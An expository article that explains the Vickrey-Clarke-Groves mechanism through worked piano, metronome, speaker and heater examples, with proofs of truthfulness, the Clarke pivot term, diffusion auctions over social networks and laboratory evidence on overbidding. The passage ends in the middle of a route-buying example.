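# The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism: charging each agent its externality, and paying rewards when buyers bring in other buyers

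## The problem of deciding from private values

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a procedure for making a joint decision when only the people affected know what each outcome is worth to them. An organiser asks everyone to report their values, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and charges each person the loss that their presence causes the others. Under that charge, nobody can do better than to report honestly. The best-known special case is the auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, but the same calculation can be used to decide whether a town should build a bridge. Since 2017, computer scientists have also applied it to sales that spread by word of mouth, where a buyer who brings in a higher bidder can receive money instead of paying it.

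VCG belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for people who have their own aims and their own information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The difficulty arises entirely because the organiser does not know the participants' preferences. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin point out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1979) that if everyone's preferences were public, she could carry out any decision rule without consulting anyone.

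### One piano, three people

A retiring music teacher wants to pass on her piano to whoever values it most. It is worth 90 dollars to Ada, 60 to Ben, 40 to Cleo and nothing to the teacher. Ada, Ben and Cleo each know their own value, but the teacher doesn't know any of the three.

Suppose the teacher asks each of them for a figure and promises the piano, free, to whoever names the highest. Ben values it at 60 but has every reason to name 100, since he gets the piano for nothing if he wins and is no worse off if he loses. Ada can name 1,000 and Cleo a million. A high report costs nothing and can only help, so the figures have no connection with the values the teacher wanted to learn, and the piano may well go to Cleo.

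If the winner pays what she reported, bidders stop exaggerating their values and start understating them. Ada values the piano at 90, so if she reports 90 and wins, she gains nothing. If Ben truthfully reports 60, she could report 61 and gain 29. But she cannot see Ben's report, and a lower bid increases her gain if she wins while reducing her chance of winning. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the Columbia economist William Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for a simple case in which N bidders each draw a value at random from the same range, starting at zero, with every value equally likely. Each bids the fraction (N − 1)/N of her value. With three bidders and values up to 100, Ada bids 60, Ben 40 and Cleo about 27.

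Ada still wins there, because everyone shades by the same proportion. When bidders differ in what they know about each other, the piano can go to someone who values it less. Vickrey also solved a case with two bidders in which, on the same scale, one bidder's value is 80 and her rival knows it, while she knows only that the rival's value lies somewhere from 0 to 100. In equilibrium (where neither can gain by changing strategy alone), the first bidder picks her bid at random between 40 and 64, and a rival who values the piano at 90 bids about 62. The first bidder therefore sometimes wins with a bid of 63, even though the piano is worth ten dollars less to her than to her rival.

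The same problem arises wherever an organiser depends on reports from people with a stake in the outcome. Vickrey began with a state agency that buys and sells a commodity and needs honest supply and demand figures from traders who profit by understating them. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, considered goods shared by a group. If each person's tax rises with the benefit she reports, she understates it, and the group buys too little. Groves (1973) observed in *Incentives in Teams* that when a company's head office coordinates many divisions, a manager may raise his own division's profit by sending the head office false information.

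### What a good rule should do

An *agent* is anyone whose report enters the decision, here Ada, Ben and Cleo. An agent's *value* for an outcome is the most she would pay for it. Ada values getting the piano at 90 and the other outcomes at 0, since she does not care which of the other two has it. An agent's *utility* is her value for the outcome minus her payment, so Ada's utility is 30 if she gets the piano for 60, and 0 if she gets no piano and pays nothing. Economists call this form of utility quasi-linear. In symbols, if $x$ is the outcome, $v_i(x)$ agent $i$'s value for it and $p_i$ her payment, then $u_i = v_i(x) - p_i$. A negative payment means that the agent receives money.

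*Social welfare* is the sum of all agents' values for the chosen outcome, $W(x) = \sum_i v_i(x)$. It is 90 if Ada gets the piano, 60 if Ben gets it and 40 if Cleo gets it. Payments don't change social welfare, because the teacher receives whatever the agents pay. If Ada pays 60, she gains 30 and the teacher gains 60. If she pays 10, she gains 80 and the teacher gains 10. The total is 90 in both cases.

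A rule is *efficient* if it always chooses the outcome with the highest reported social welfare. The word "reported" matters. A teacher who follows an efficient rule and hears 100 from Ben and 90 from Ada gives the piano to Ben, and 30 dollars of real value goes missing. Efficiency is therefore worth little unless the reports are honest, and that needs a property of its own. A rule is *truthful* if honest reporting is a best strategy for every agent whatever the others report. Write $x(b_i, b_{-i})$ for the outcome when agent $i$ reports $b_i$ and the others report $b_{-i}$, and $p_i(b_i, b_{-i})$ for her payment. Truthfulness then requires, for every agent, every true value $v_i$ and every set of reports,

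$$v_i(x(v_i, b_{-i})) - p_i(v_i, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(x(b_i, b_{-i})) - p_i(b_i, b_{-i}).$$

Truthfulness is a strong requirement, since a single counterexample shows that a rule lacks it. If winners pay their own bids and Ben bids 60, Ada gains 0 by bidding honestly and 29 by bidding 61, so that rule is not truthful. Under a truthful rule, Ada does not need to guess what Ben will do. Truthful rules are also commonly called "strategyproof" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible".

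In a sale that spreads from buyer to buyer, each buyer reports a bid and the set of neighbours she has told. *Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2017) extended truthfulness to cover both. Cleo must never gain by misstating her value or by hiding the piano sale from a friend who might outbid her.

A rule is *individually rational* if an honest agent never ends up worse off than by staying out. A rule that charges the winner her own bid is individually rational, because an honest Ada ends with 0 and so do the losers. A rule with a five-dollar entry fee is not, because Ben reports honestly, loses, and ends at −5. A rule is *no-deficit*, or "weakly budget balanced" in much of the literature, if the organiser receives at least as much as she pays out. If Ada pays 60 dollars and the teacher pays nobody, the teacher is 60 dollars ahead. If the teacher has also promised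 25 dollars each to three acquaintances for spreading the word, she pays out 75 and loses 15 on the sale.

VCG bases each agent's payment on her *externality*, the change that her presence makes to the welfare of all the others. Without Ada, Ben would have the piano and the others' welfare would be 60. With her there, Ben and Cleo have nothing, so her externality is −60 and VCG charges her 60. Ben's externality is 0, because Ada has the piano whether he takes part or not. An externality can also be positive. Suppose Ada heard of the sale only through Cleo. Without Cleo, the teacher would know only of Ben, and the others' welfare would be 60. With Cleo, Ada gets the piano and the others' welfare is 90, so Cleo's externality is +30 even though she doesn't get the piano.

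Most of these properties are easy to get if the organiser gives up another. If a teacher draws lots and ignores all reports, the rule is truthful, individually rational and no-deficit, but its average welfare is only about 63 out of a possible 90. Charging each agent its own bid loses no money and harms no honest agent, but agents can gain by understating their values. VCG is both efficient and truthful, and whether the organiser can also avoid a deficit depends on what she is deciding.

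### Why it is enough to ask for values

An organiser loses nothing by considering only rules that ask agents for their values directly. She could instead run several rounds of bidding, post a falling price, or let the agents haggle. But if each agent has a best strategy given her value in such a procedure, the organiser can ask for the values and play those strategies on the agents' behalf, which leads to the same outcome. Honesty is then a best reply, because a lie would make the organiser play a strategy that the agent had chosen not to use.

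This is the *revelation principle*. If the teacher collects values and charges the winner two thirds of her report, Ada reports 90 and pays 60, as she would by shading her own bid in Vickrey's three-bidder case. Honest reporting is optimal only in the sense that the original strategies were. Shading by a third was best only on average, given Ada's beliefs about her rivals, so honesty is also best only on average. If she knew that Ben had reported 60, she would report 61 and pay about 41. A procedure becomes a truthful rule in the full sense only if its strategies are best whatever the others do.

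The Academy credits the first version of the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and its most general form to Roger Myerson. But Dasgupta and his co-authors stress that the direct version may have other equilibria besides the honest one, with outcomes the designer did not want. Theorists usually respond by assuming that an agent will be honest if lying would not make it better off.

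### What the results assume

Agents must be able to pay and receive money, and a dollar must be worth the same to an agent whatever the outcome and however much she has already paid. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that when people's preferences are unrestricted, only a trivial procedure can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy. The Academy summarizes his result and a similar one by Mark Satterthwaite as showing that, in quite general settings, the only such rule is dictatorship, where one agent, picked in advance, always gets her favourite outcome. VCG avoids this limit because everyone values money in the same simple way.

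The assumption that a person's values don't depend on her wealth is never exactly true. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) describes a voter who would pay 22 dollars to have option B instead of C, and 32 to have A instead of B. Adding these, she should pay 54 for A instead of C. Her real limit may be 50, because after spending 22 dollars she is poorer and might pay only 28 for the next step. A single list of values can't represent this. The error hardly matters for a piano, but it could for a house.

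Agents must also have no binding budgets. Suppose the piano is worth 90 dollars to Ada but she has only 50. If the teacher awards it to her at a price of 60, she cannot pay. If she may report no more than she can spend, the piano goes to Ben, and 30 dollars of welfare is lost. A rule that uses only money offers cannot distinguish a low value from a small budget. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists auctions with budget constraints as a distinct variant of the network sale.

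Finally, each agent must know her own value, and learning the others' values must not change it. Ada wants to play the piano, so learning that Ben values it at 60 doesn't change her own value of 90. Dealers who buy to resell don't meet this condition. Vickrey's example is wholesalers who will all sell in the same retail market, for whom appraising the goods is nearly the same task as guessing what rivals think of them. A dealer who wins and then discovers that everyone else bid low has reason to think the goods may be worth less than she thought.

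### Who contributed what

In 1961 Vickrey published both of his main ideas, the second-price auction and a scheme for a state marketing agency. The agency would pay each supplier and charge each buyer on terms that made correct reports the most profitable. He saw at once that the agency would pay out more than it took in, and doubted that anyone could ever justify running the scheme in full.

In 1971, Clarke solved the public-goods version with a two-part charge. Nothing a person reports can change the fixed part of her charge. Groves reached a similar solution for the managers of a divided company, which he published in 1973 after presenting an earlier version at a congress in Cambridge in September 1970. According to Tideman and Tullock, neither man knew of the other's work or of Vickrey's. They add that Clarke's papers had made very little impression on economists, partly because the idea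 ran against the profession's intuitions and partly because he was hard to read. Before 1970, according to the Academy, economists generally believed that no group could provide public goods at an efficient level, because people would not reveal what they were willing to pay.

The network version dates from 2017. In the model of Li and colleagues, a seller can reach only her own neighbours, and everyone else hears of the sale only if a buyer tells them. They showed that charging each buyer her externality still makes bidding honestly and telling every neighbour a best strategy, but that the seller can pay out more than she receives. They proposed a different payment rule that avoids this loss. They presented theirs as the first model of selling an item through a social network, though *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions* (2025) lists a 2017 paper by Lee alongside it among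 the field's earliest work.

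## Selling one item at the second-highest bid

The simplest use of VCG is the sale of one item. Each buyer hands in a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the music teacher is also selling a metronome, which is worth 10 dollars to Ada, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cleo, and all three bid those amounts. Ada gets the metronome, pays 8 dollars and gains 2. Ben and Cleo get nothing and pay nothing.

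Economists call this the second-price auction or the Vickrey auction, although sellers used it long before Vickrey analysed it. Goethe sold a manuscript this way in 1797, and stamp collectors were using it by 1893.

Ada pays 8 because that is the loss she causes the others. Without her, Ben would have had the metronome, which is worth 8 to him. This 8 is the Clarke pivot term for the sale, the best the others could have done without her. Ben and Cleo displace nobody, so they pay nothing. With any number of bidders, the winner displaces only the next-highest one, because only one person can get the item.

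The rule is individually rational, since an honest winner never pays more than her value, and no-deficit, since the teacher never pays anyone.

### Why honest bidding is best

A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. Let $v$ be her value, $b$ her bid and $m$ the highest bid among her rivals. If $b > m$, she wins and pays $m$, so her utility is $v - m$. If $b < m$, she loses and her utility is 0. She therefore wants to win when $m < v$ and lose when $m > v$, and bidding $v$ ensures both.

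Suppose she overbids, so that $b > v$.

- If $m < v$, she wins with either bid and pays $m$ either way.
- If $v < m < b$, the honest bid loses and gives her 0. The overbid wins at a price above her value, so she loses $m - v$.
- If $m > b$, she loses with either bid.

Now suppose she underbids, so that $b < v$.

- If $m < b$, she wins with either bid and pays $m$ either way.
- If $b < m < v$, the honest bid wins and gives her $v - m$, which is positive. The underbid loses and gives her 0.
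- If $m > v$, she loses with either bid.

Ties don't change the result. When $m = v$, winning and losing are both worth 0 to her, and when $m = b$, she gets one of the two outcomes already listed, neither of which beats honesty. Here is Ada's utility, with her value of 10, for three possible bids:

| Highest rival bid | Ada bids 7 | Ada bids 10 | Ada bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
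| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the entry in the middle column is at least as high as the others. The argument holds however the rivals choose their bids and however Ada feels about risk, and she could do no better even if she had seen Ben's bid. But it assumes that she acts alone. If Ben agreed to bid only 5, Ada would save 3 dollars, which she could share with him.

Vickrey also considered charging the winner only the third-highest bid, but found that bidders would then bid above their values. In the metronome sale, Ben could bid 11, beat Ada, pay Cleo's bid of 5 and gain 3.

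### Vickrey's case for the rule

Vickrey started from the ordinary ascending auction, in which people call out higher and higher prices until nobody wants to go on. Ben stops at 8, so Ada buys the metronome at about 8. Vickrey contrasted this with the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, so each bidder has to guess how long she can safely wait. Bidders face the same problem in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays her own bid, because each must pick a price without knowing what the others would pay. Vickrey then looked for a sealed-bid sale that would match the ascending auction as closely as the first-price auction matches the Dutch one. The second-price rule does so, because a sealed bid of 10 has the same effect as staying in an ascending auction until the price reaches 10.

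The rule also saves bidders work. A bidder needs to know only what the item is worth to her, whereas in a first-price auction she also has to estimate what her rivals think it is worth and how they will bid. Vickrey expected that this saving might attract more bidders, which would raise the seller's price.

A seller might still object that the rule gives away the gap between the two highest bids. But bidders bid less when they have to pay their own bids, and in Vickrey's symmetric case the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose there are $N$ bidders, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The highest value is $N/(N+1)$ on average, and first-price bidders each bid the fraction $(N-1)/N$ of their values, so the average price is

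$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}=\frac{N-1}{N+1}.$$

In the second-price auction, the price is the second-highest value. For that to be $v$, one bidder must have the value $v$, one of the other $N-1$ must be above it, and the remaining $N-2$ must be below. The average price is therefore

$$\int_0^1 v\cdot N(N-1)\,v^{N-2}(1-v)\,dv = N(N-1)\left(\frac{1}{N}-\frac{1}{N+1}\right)=\frac{N-1}{N+1}.$$

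With three bidders and values up to 100 dollars, the first-price and second-price auctions both bring in 50 dollars on average. The second-price auction is riskier for the seller because the second-highest value varies more from sale to sale than the winning first-price bid does. Vickrey calculated that with $N$ bidders, the variance of the second-price auction's price is $2N/(N-1)$ times that of the first-price auction's. With three bidders, the standard deviation is about 22 dollars in the second-price auction and 13 in the first-price auction.

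First-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same on average only if the bidders are alike. In Vickrey's asymmetric case, where only one bidder's value is known, the first-price auction earns more on average if that value is above about 43 on a scale of 0 to 100, and less if it is below. Switching to the second-price rule never lowers total welfare, but the buyers may gain more than the total improvement, which leaves the seller worse off.

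Vickrey also noted that the winner has to trust the seller about a bid she never saw. A dishonest teacher could ask a friend to put in a late bid of 9.99, and Ada would pay almost 2 dollars more. Vickrey suggested that the seller show the winner the second-highest bid, and that bidders send their bids to a trustworthy third party who would pass them all on at once. He worried more about bribery. An agent selling on the owner's behalf could join Ada in paying Ben to keep quiet, then record Cleo's 5 as the price. Vickrey conceded that if nobody could prevent this kind of corruption, it would be a serious disadvantage of the second-price method.

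### Adding a reserve price

A reserve price is the lowest price the seller will accept. The highest bidder wins only if she bids at least the reserve, and she pays the higher of the reserve and the second-highest bid. If the teacher sets a reserve of 9 for the metronome, Ada pays 9 instead of 8. With a reserve of 7 she still pays 8, and with a reserve of 12 nobody gets the metronome.

Honest bidding is still a best strategy. The reserve acts as one more rival bid, so the proof by cases works as before if $m$ stands for the larger of the reserve and the highest rival bid. Bidders don't need to know the reserve in advance, but it must not depend on the bid of the person who pays it. If the teacher opened the envelopes first and then set the reserve just under the highest bid, Ada would pay almost exactly what she bid, so she would do better to bid less than the item is worth to her.

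Whether the sale is still efficient depends on what the item is worth to the seller. If the metronome is worth 6 dollars to the teacher, a reserve of 6 is efficient, because she should keep it if nobody values it more. A reserve above her own value can raise her revenue, but it sometimes leaves the item with her when a buyer values it more.

Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. Without a reserve, the average price is 33 dollars and the average welfare is 67. With a reserve of 50, the seller earns 42 on average. But one time in four both values are below 50 and the item goes unsold, so average welfare falls to 58. With ten bidders, the same reserve would change the outcome in only about one auction in a hundred, so a reserve matters mostly when there are few buyers.

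### How people bid in the laboratory

Economists can test whether people bid honestly by privately telling each subject, before the auction, what the item is worth to her. They pay the winner her value minus the price. Because they set the values, they can compare every bid with the bidder's true value.

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, compared second-price auctions with ascending clock auctions. According to EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, the clock price rose in small steps, bidders who dropped out could not return, and everyone knew how many were left. In the sealed-bid version, the experimenters wrote all the bids on a blackboard after each sale. Theory predicts the same prices in both formats, but clock prices settled at the predicted level after a few rounds, while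 winning bids in the second-price auctions averaged 11 percent above the predicted price and stayed too high.

Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, measured the overbidding in a simpler setting. Business and economics students at the University of Houston bid in groups of 5 or 10 for items whose values ranged from $0 to $28.30. With 5 bidders, 67.2% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27.0% were within five cents of it and 5.7% were below. With 10 bidders, the figures were 57.9%, 32.5% and 9.6%. A statistical fit showed that bidders added a roughly constant markup of about a dollar to their values. Kagel and Levin note that earlier experiments in which bidders seemed to learn the honest strategy had prohibited bids above value, the most common mistake.

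The subjects did respond to the rules. As theory predicts, about 90 percent of bids were below value when the winner paid her own bid, and more than 80 percent were above value when she paid the third-highest bid. But in the second-price auctions, losing money hardly ever taught them to bid their true values. Kagel and Levin explain this by suggesting that bidders see an overbid as a free way to improve their chances, since somebody else's bid sets the price, and that it usually loses them no money. With 5 bidders, a winner lost money only a quarter of the time, so a given bidder lost money in about one auction in twenty. Kagel and Levin rejected spite as a motive because bidders with low values did not add a bigger markup, as they might if they wanted to hurt their rivals. They also rejected the enjoyment of winning, because it should have led people to overbid in the clock auctions too.

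Later work also found persistent overbidding, with two qualifications. *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (Harstad, 2000) found that people kept overbidding even with experience of sealed second-price auctions, but that those who had first bid in an ascending auction bid closer to their values afterwards. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a re-analysis of Kagel and Levin's data, found that people overbid as often at the end as at the start, but the item more often went to the person who valued it most. It attributes this to overbids becoming more similar in size. If everyone overbids by the same amount, the person with the highest value still wins but pays the seller more.

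### Obvious strategy-proofness

People find a clock auction easier, even though choosing when to drop out is the same decision as choosing a bid. Shengwu Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed that this is because some truthful rules are easier than others to recognise as truthful. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a person might first depart from it, the worst that can happen if she follows it is at least as good as the best that can happen if she departs. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy.

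The clock auction passes this test. Suppose the item is worth 10 dollars to Ada and the price is now 7. If she quits, she gets 0. If she stays in and plans to leave at 10, the worst she can get is also 0. Once the price is above 10, the best she can get by staying is 0, which she can get for certain by quitting.

Bidding one's true value in the sealed auction is not obviously dominant. Suppose Ada values the item at 10. If she bids 11, she might win at a price of 6 and gain 4, while if she bids 10, she might lose and gain 0. The best result of overbidding is therefore better than the worst result of bidding her value. To see that 10 is the better bid, she has to hold the rivals' bids fixed and compare the two bids case by case, as the proof above does. She would then see that whenever 11 wins at 6, so does 10. Li proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person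 can recognise as dominant without this kind of reasoning.

He also proved that these rules are the ones a seller can run when each bidder can check only her own dealings with the seller. This bears on Vickrey's worry about invented bids. If Ada suspects that the teacher will make up a rival bid just below hers, she has a reason to bid less than her true value in a sealed-bid auction. In a clock auction, her best choice is still to stay in until the price reaches 10 and then leave, even if some of the other bidders don't exist.

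Li tested the idea on 144 subjects at Ohio State University, in groups of four. Eighteen groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and another eighteen played ten rounds of an ascending clock auction. He measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly. In the first five rounds, the average gap was 8.04 dollars with sealed bids and 3.19 dollars with the clock. In the last five, it was 4.99 and 1.77 dollars. These errors were large compared with the profit of about 4 dollars that an honest winner could expect. To check that people weren't just more familiar with ascending auctions, Li then made both formats unfamiliar by adding a random surcharge of up to 3 dollars to the price. Bidders still made smaller errors with the clock.

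These results show that the clock works better, but not that obviousness is the reason. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022) separated three ways in which a clock auction differs from a sealed one: bidders see a clock, bid step by step as it runs, and learn when rivals drop out. By Li's theory, only the step-by-step bidding should make honesty obvious, but it had no significant effect, while the other two had highly significant effects. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) likewise reports that displaying a clock, while bidders still submit ordinary sealed bids, removes about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction with visible exits. Obvious strategy-proofness predicts no improvement from the display alone. It correctly predicts which format people bid better in, but much of the improvement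 seems to come from how the auction is presented. A seller who has to use sealed bids may therefore be able to reduce mistakes by changing the display.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have also made mistakes in these auctions, but by bidding too low. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older or smaller models bid against copies of themselves, with values from 0 to 49 dollars. In sealed second-price auctions, all four underbid, by an average of 0.5 to 5.3 dollars. In clock auctions, the average shortfall fell to between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars. More capable models bid close to their values even without a clock. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two small Llama models. The bidder with the highest value won all 60 auctions, but the winner bid exactly its value every time with one model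 and only once with the other.

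## Computing the payments for any joint decision

In the metronome sale, Ada pays for the loss she causes Ben. An organiser can work out the same kind of charge for any joint decision, as long as she can compare the possible outcomes. The outcomes might be ways of dividing several items among bidders, building a bridge or not, or routes for sending a message. Each agent reports a value for every outcome, so a report is now a function $b_i(x)$ instead of a single bid. The organiser then takes three steps.

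1. She adds up the reported values for each outcome and chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total.
2. For each agent in turn, she leaves that agent out and finds the highest total that the others could reach.
3. She charges the agent this total minus the value that the others get from $x^*$.

With ten agents, she solves one problem to make the decision and up to ten more to set the payments. She can often skip some of these. If nobody reports a negative value, an agent who gets no value from $x^*$ owes nothing, because the other agents' total value is already as high as it can be. This is why losers in a second-price auction pay nothing.

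Agents don't always have to write out a value for every outcome. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, describe how a retailer and a supplier could use the procedure to plan deliveries for many warehouses over several weeks. Each side has a program that receives prices and a proposed plan, then returns its side's preferred plan. A coordinator adjusts the prices and the proposal until the two sides' plans agree, which gives $x^*$. To find one side's payment, the coordinator repeats the process without that side.

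### The Groves payment and why honesty is best

The proof that honest reporting is a best strategy covers a whole family of payment rules. Suppose that agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = h_i(b_{-i}) - \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the other agents' reports. The organiser gives agent $i$ the value that the others reported for the chosen outcome, and takes back an amount that agent $i$ cannot influence. A *Groves mechanism* is a rule that chooses the efficient outcome and uses payments of this form.

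If agent $i$'s true values are $v_i$, her utility is

$$u_i = v_i(x^*) - p_i = \Big[v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*)\Big] - h_i(b_{-i}).$$

Her report can't change $h_i$, and it can change the bracket only by changing which outcome the organiser chooses. The bracket is total welfare, with her own value counted truthfully and the others' values counted as reported. If she reports $v_i$, the organiser chooses the outcome that maximises the bracket, so no other report can give her a higher payoff, whether or not the other agents are honest.

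Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the payment works because an agent's own value and the others' values add up to social welfare, so each agent gains most when welfare is highest. In the metronome sale with $h_i$ set to zero, Ada would get a metronome worth 10 dollars to her, and Ben and Cleo would each get 10 dollars in cash. Each of them would gain 10 dollars, equal to the social welfare, but the teacher would have to pay out 20 dollars.

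Groves arrived at this payment by asking how a company should pay its division managers. The head office shares out a resource such as capital, but only the managers know how much their divisions could earn with it. Groves first considered two familiar schemes. In one, a manager earns a wage if he makes the right decisions and nothing otherwise, but the head office would already need to know the right decisions. In the other, every manager gets a share of total profit. This requires the head office to know much less, but everyone's pay falls when one manager decides badly.

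In Groves's scheme, a manager keeps his division's profit, pays a fixed charge, and receives the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, given all the messages she has received. Other managers' bad decisions don't reduce his pay, although their messages can affect it. Groves stated his theorem for managers who expect one another to behave optimally, but the proof above doesn't need this assumption.

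He also showed that the head can present the payments as prices for the resource. These prices are unusual because each division generally faces a different one. If all the divisions are alike, they face the same price schedule, and the price per unit falls as a division takes more.

### The Clarke pivot term

The choice of $h_i$ doesn't affect honesty, but it determines how much money changes hands. The three-step procedure uses the *Clarke pivot term*, which is the best welfare the others could have had without the agent:

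$$h_i(b_{-i}) = \max_{x\in X_{-i}} \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x).$$

Here $X_{-i}$ is the set of outcomes that are possible without agent $i$. The payment becomes

$$p_i = \max_{x\in X_{-i}} \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*).$$

Agent $i$'s payment is the others' welfare without her minus their welfare with her, which is her externality with the sign reversed. *Incentive-based Decentralization* credits Tideman and Tullock with the general principle of charging people for what their choices cost everybody else and paying them for any benefit.

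Substituting the pivot term into the utility of an honest agent gives

$$u_i = \Big[v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*)\Big] - \max_{x\in X_{-i}} \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x).$$

The bracket is social welfare with agent $i$, and the last term is social welfare without her. Her utility therefore equals her marginal contribution to social welfare.

The second-price auction is a special case of the VCG mechanism. In the metronome sale, the pivot term for Ada is Ben's 8, and the others get nothing when she wins, so she pays 8. Her gain of 2 equals the welfare she adds, since total welfare is 8 without her and 10 with her.

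The formula also covers sales of several identical items. If the teacher had two metronomes, Ada and Ben would get one each. Removing either of them would let Cleo have one, so Ada and Ben would each pay Cleo's value of 5. In general, when each bidder wants only one item, every winner pays the highest losing bid.

An agent is *pivotal* if the organiser would choose differently without her. According to the lecture notes *The VCG Mechanism*, economists also call VCG the "pivot mechanism" because only pivotal agents pay in settings like these.

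### Two items and a bidder who wants both

Suppose the teacher is selling the left speaker (A) and right speaker (B) of a stereo. Ada wants only the complete pair, which is worth 10 dollars to her. Ben's left speaker is broken, so A is worth 6 dollars to him and B is worth nothing. Cleo needs a right speaker, so B is worth 7 dollars to her and A is worth nothing.

The teacher can sell both speakers to Ada or sell one each to Ben and Cleo. Any other division gives lower total welfare. This table shows the welfare of each outcome, first for everyone and then with one person left out.

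| Outcome | Everyone | Without Ada | Without Ben | Without Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada gets both | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben gets A, Cleo gets B | 13 | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Payment of the person left out | | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The second outcome has the higher total, so Ben and Cleo win. To find a payment, the teacher takes the highest number in that person's column and subtracts the number in the winning row. Without Ben, the best outcome would give both speakers to Ada, for a welfare of 10. With Ben, the others get only Cleo's 7, so he pays 3. Without Cleo, the others could again get 10, but with her they get only Ben's 6, so she pays 4. Ada pays nothing because her presence doesn't change the outcome.

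Ben gains 6 − 3 = 3 and Cleo gains 7 − 4 = 3. Each of them raises social welfare from 10 to 13, so each agent's gain equals that agent's marginal contribution.

Ben's price is also the lowest bid that could have won. With Cleo at 7, he wins if he bids more than 3 and loses if he bids less. With Ben at 6, Cleo wins if she bids more than 4. Like Ada in the metronome sale, neither can lower the price by bidding less. The teacher collects 7 dollars for speakers that Ada would have paid up to 10 for, so an efficient sale can bring in less than a losing bidder offered.

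### A project that three people share

Clarke wanted to stop people from understating the value of goods they share. His solution begins by assigning each person a share of the cost in advance, with the shares adding up to the full cost.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo rent a cold practice room together, and a heater costs 30 dollars. They agree to pay 10 dollars each if they buy it. The heater is worth 25 to Ada, 8 to Ben and 5 to Cleo. After each pays their share, its net value is 15 to Ada, −2 to Ben and −5 to Cleo. These add up to 8, so the group buys the heater.

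Without Ada, the net values would add up to −7, so Ben and Cleo would not buy the heater and their welfare would be 0. With Ada, the group buys it, and Ben and Cleo lose 7 between them. Ada therefore pays a pivot tax of 0 − (−7) = 7 on top of her share. Without Ben, the total would be 15 − 5 = 10, and without Cleo it would be 15 − 2 = 13. The group would buy the heater in both cases, so Ben and Cleo pay no tax.

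Ada ends with 25 − 10 − 7 = 8, which is the whole net benefit of the project, because the group would not buy the heater without her. If she reported 16 to avoid the tax, the reported values would total only 29, the group would not buy the heater, and she would lose her gain of 8. Reporting 100 would leave her tax at 7. Ben would rather not have the heater, and he could block it by reporting −1, which amounts to claiming that it would make the room worse for him. But he would then be pivotal, because he would deprive Ada and Cleo of a net benefit of 10. He would pay a tax of 10 to avoid a loss of 2.

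Clarke described the charge for goods that a group can buy in any quantity, and his version gives the same answer here. He first works out what the group would do if Ada's value equaled her assigned price of 10. The total would be 10 + 8 + 5 = 23, less than the cost of 30, so the group would not buy the heater and the fixed part of her charge is 0. Her actual report changes the decision, so she pays the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover, 30 − 13 = 17. This equals her share of 10 plus the tax of 7.

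The group collects 37 dollars for a heater that costs 30. In Clarke's system, contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it, so members may be tempted to make side deals to reduce the excess. Clarke argued that this temptation is negligible in all but very small groups. He estimated that the excess is at most 0.05 percent of the cost when a group has more than ten members and the assigned prices differ from the ideal ones by ten percent on average. This estimate depends on simplifying assumptions about demand.

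Without assigned shares, the organiser would bear the cost herself and charge only the pivotal agents. Nisan treats the project this way by adding the government as an extra agent whose value for building is minus the cost. Ada would again pay 17 dollars, but Ben and Cleo would pay nothing and would gain 8 and 5 dollars. The organiser would be 13 dollars short because a pivotal agent pays her value minus the project's entire net benefit, here 25 − 8 = 17. These payments can't add up to more than the cost, and usually add up to less. Clarke's shares remove the shortfall, but they leave Ben 2 dollars and Cleo 5 dollars worse off than with no project.

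### Buying a route from several owners

The same calculation works when the organiser is buying. Suppose she wants to send data from one city to another. The cheapest route uses Dora's link, which costs her 2 to operate, and then Emil's, which costs him 3. Finn owns a direct link, which costs him 9. The organiser must buy one of the routes, and only the owners know their costs.

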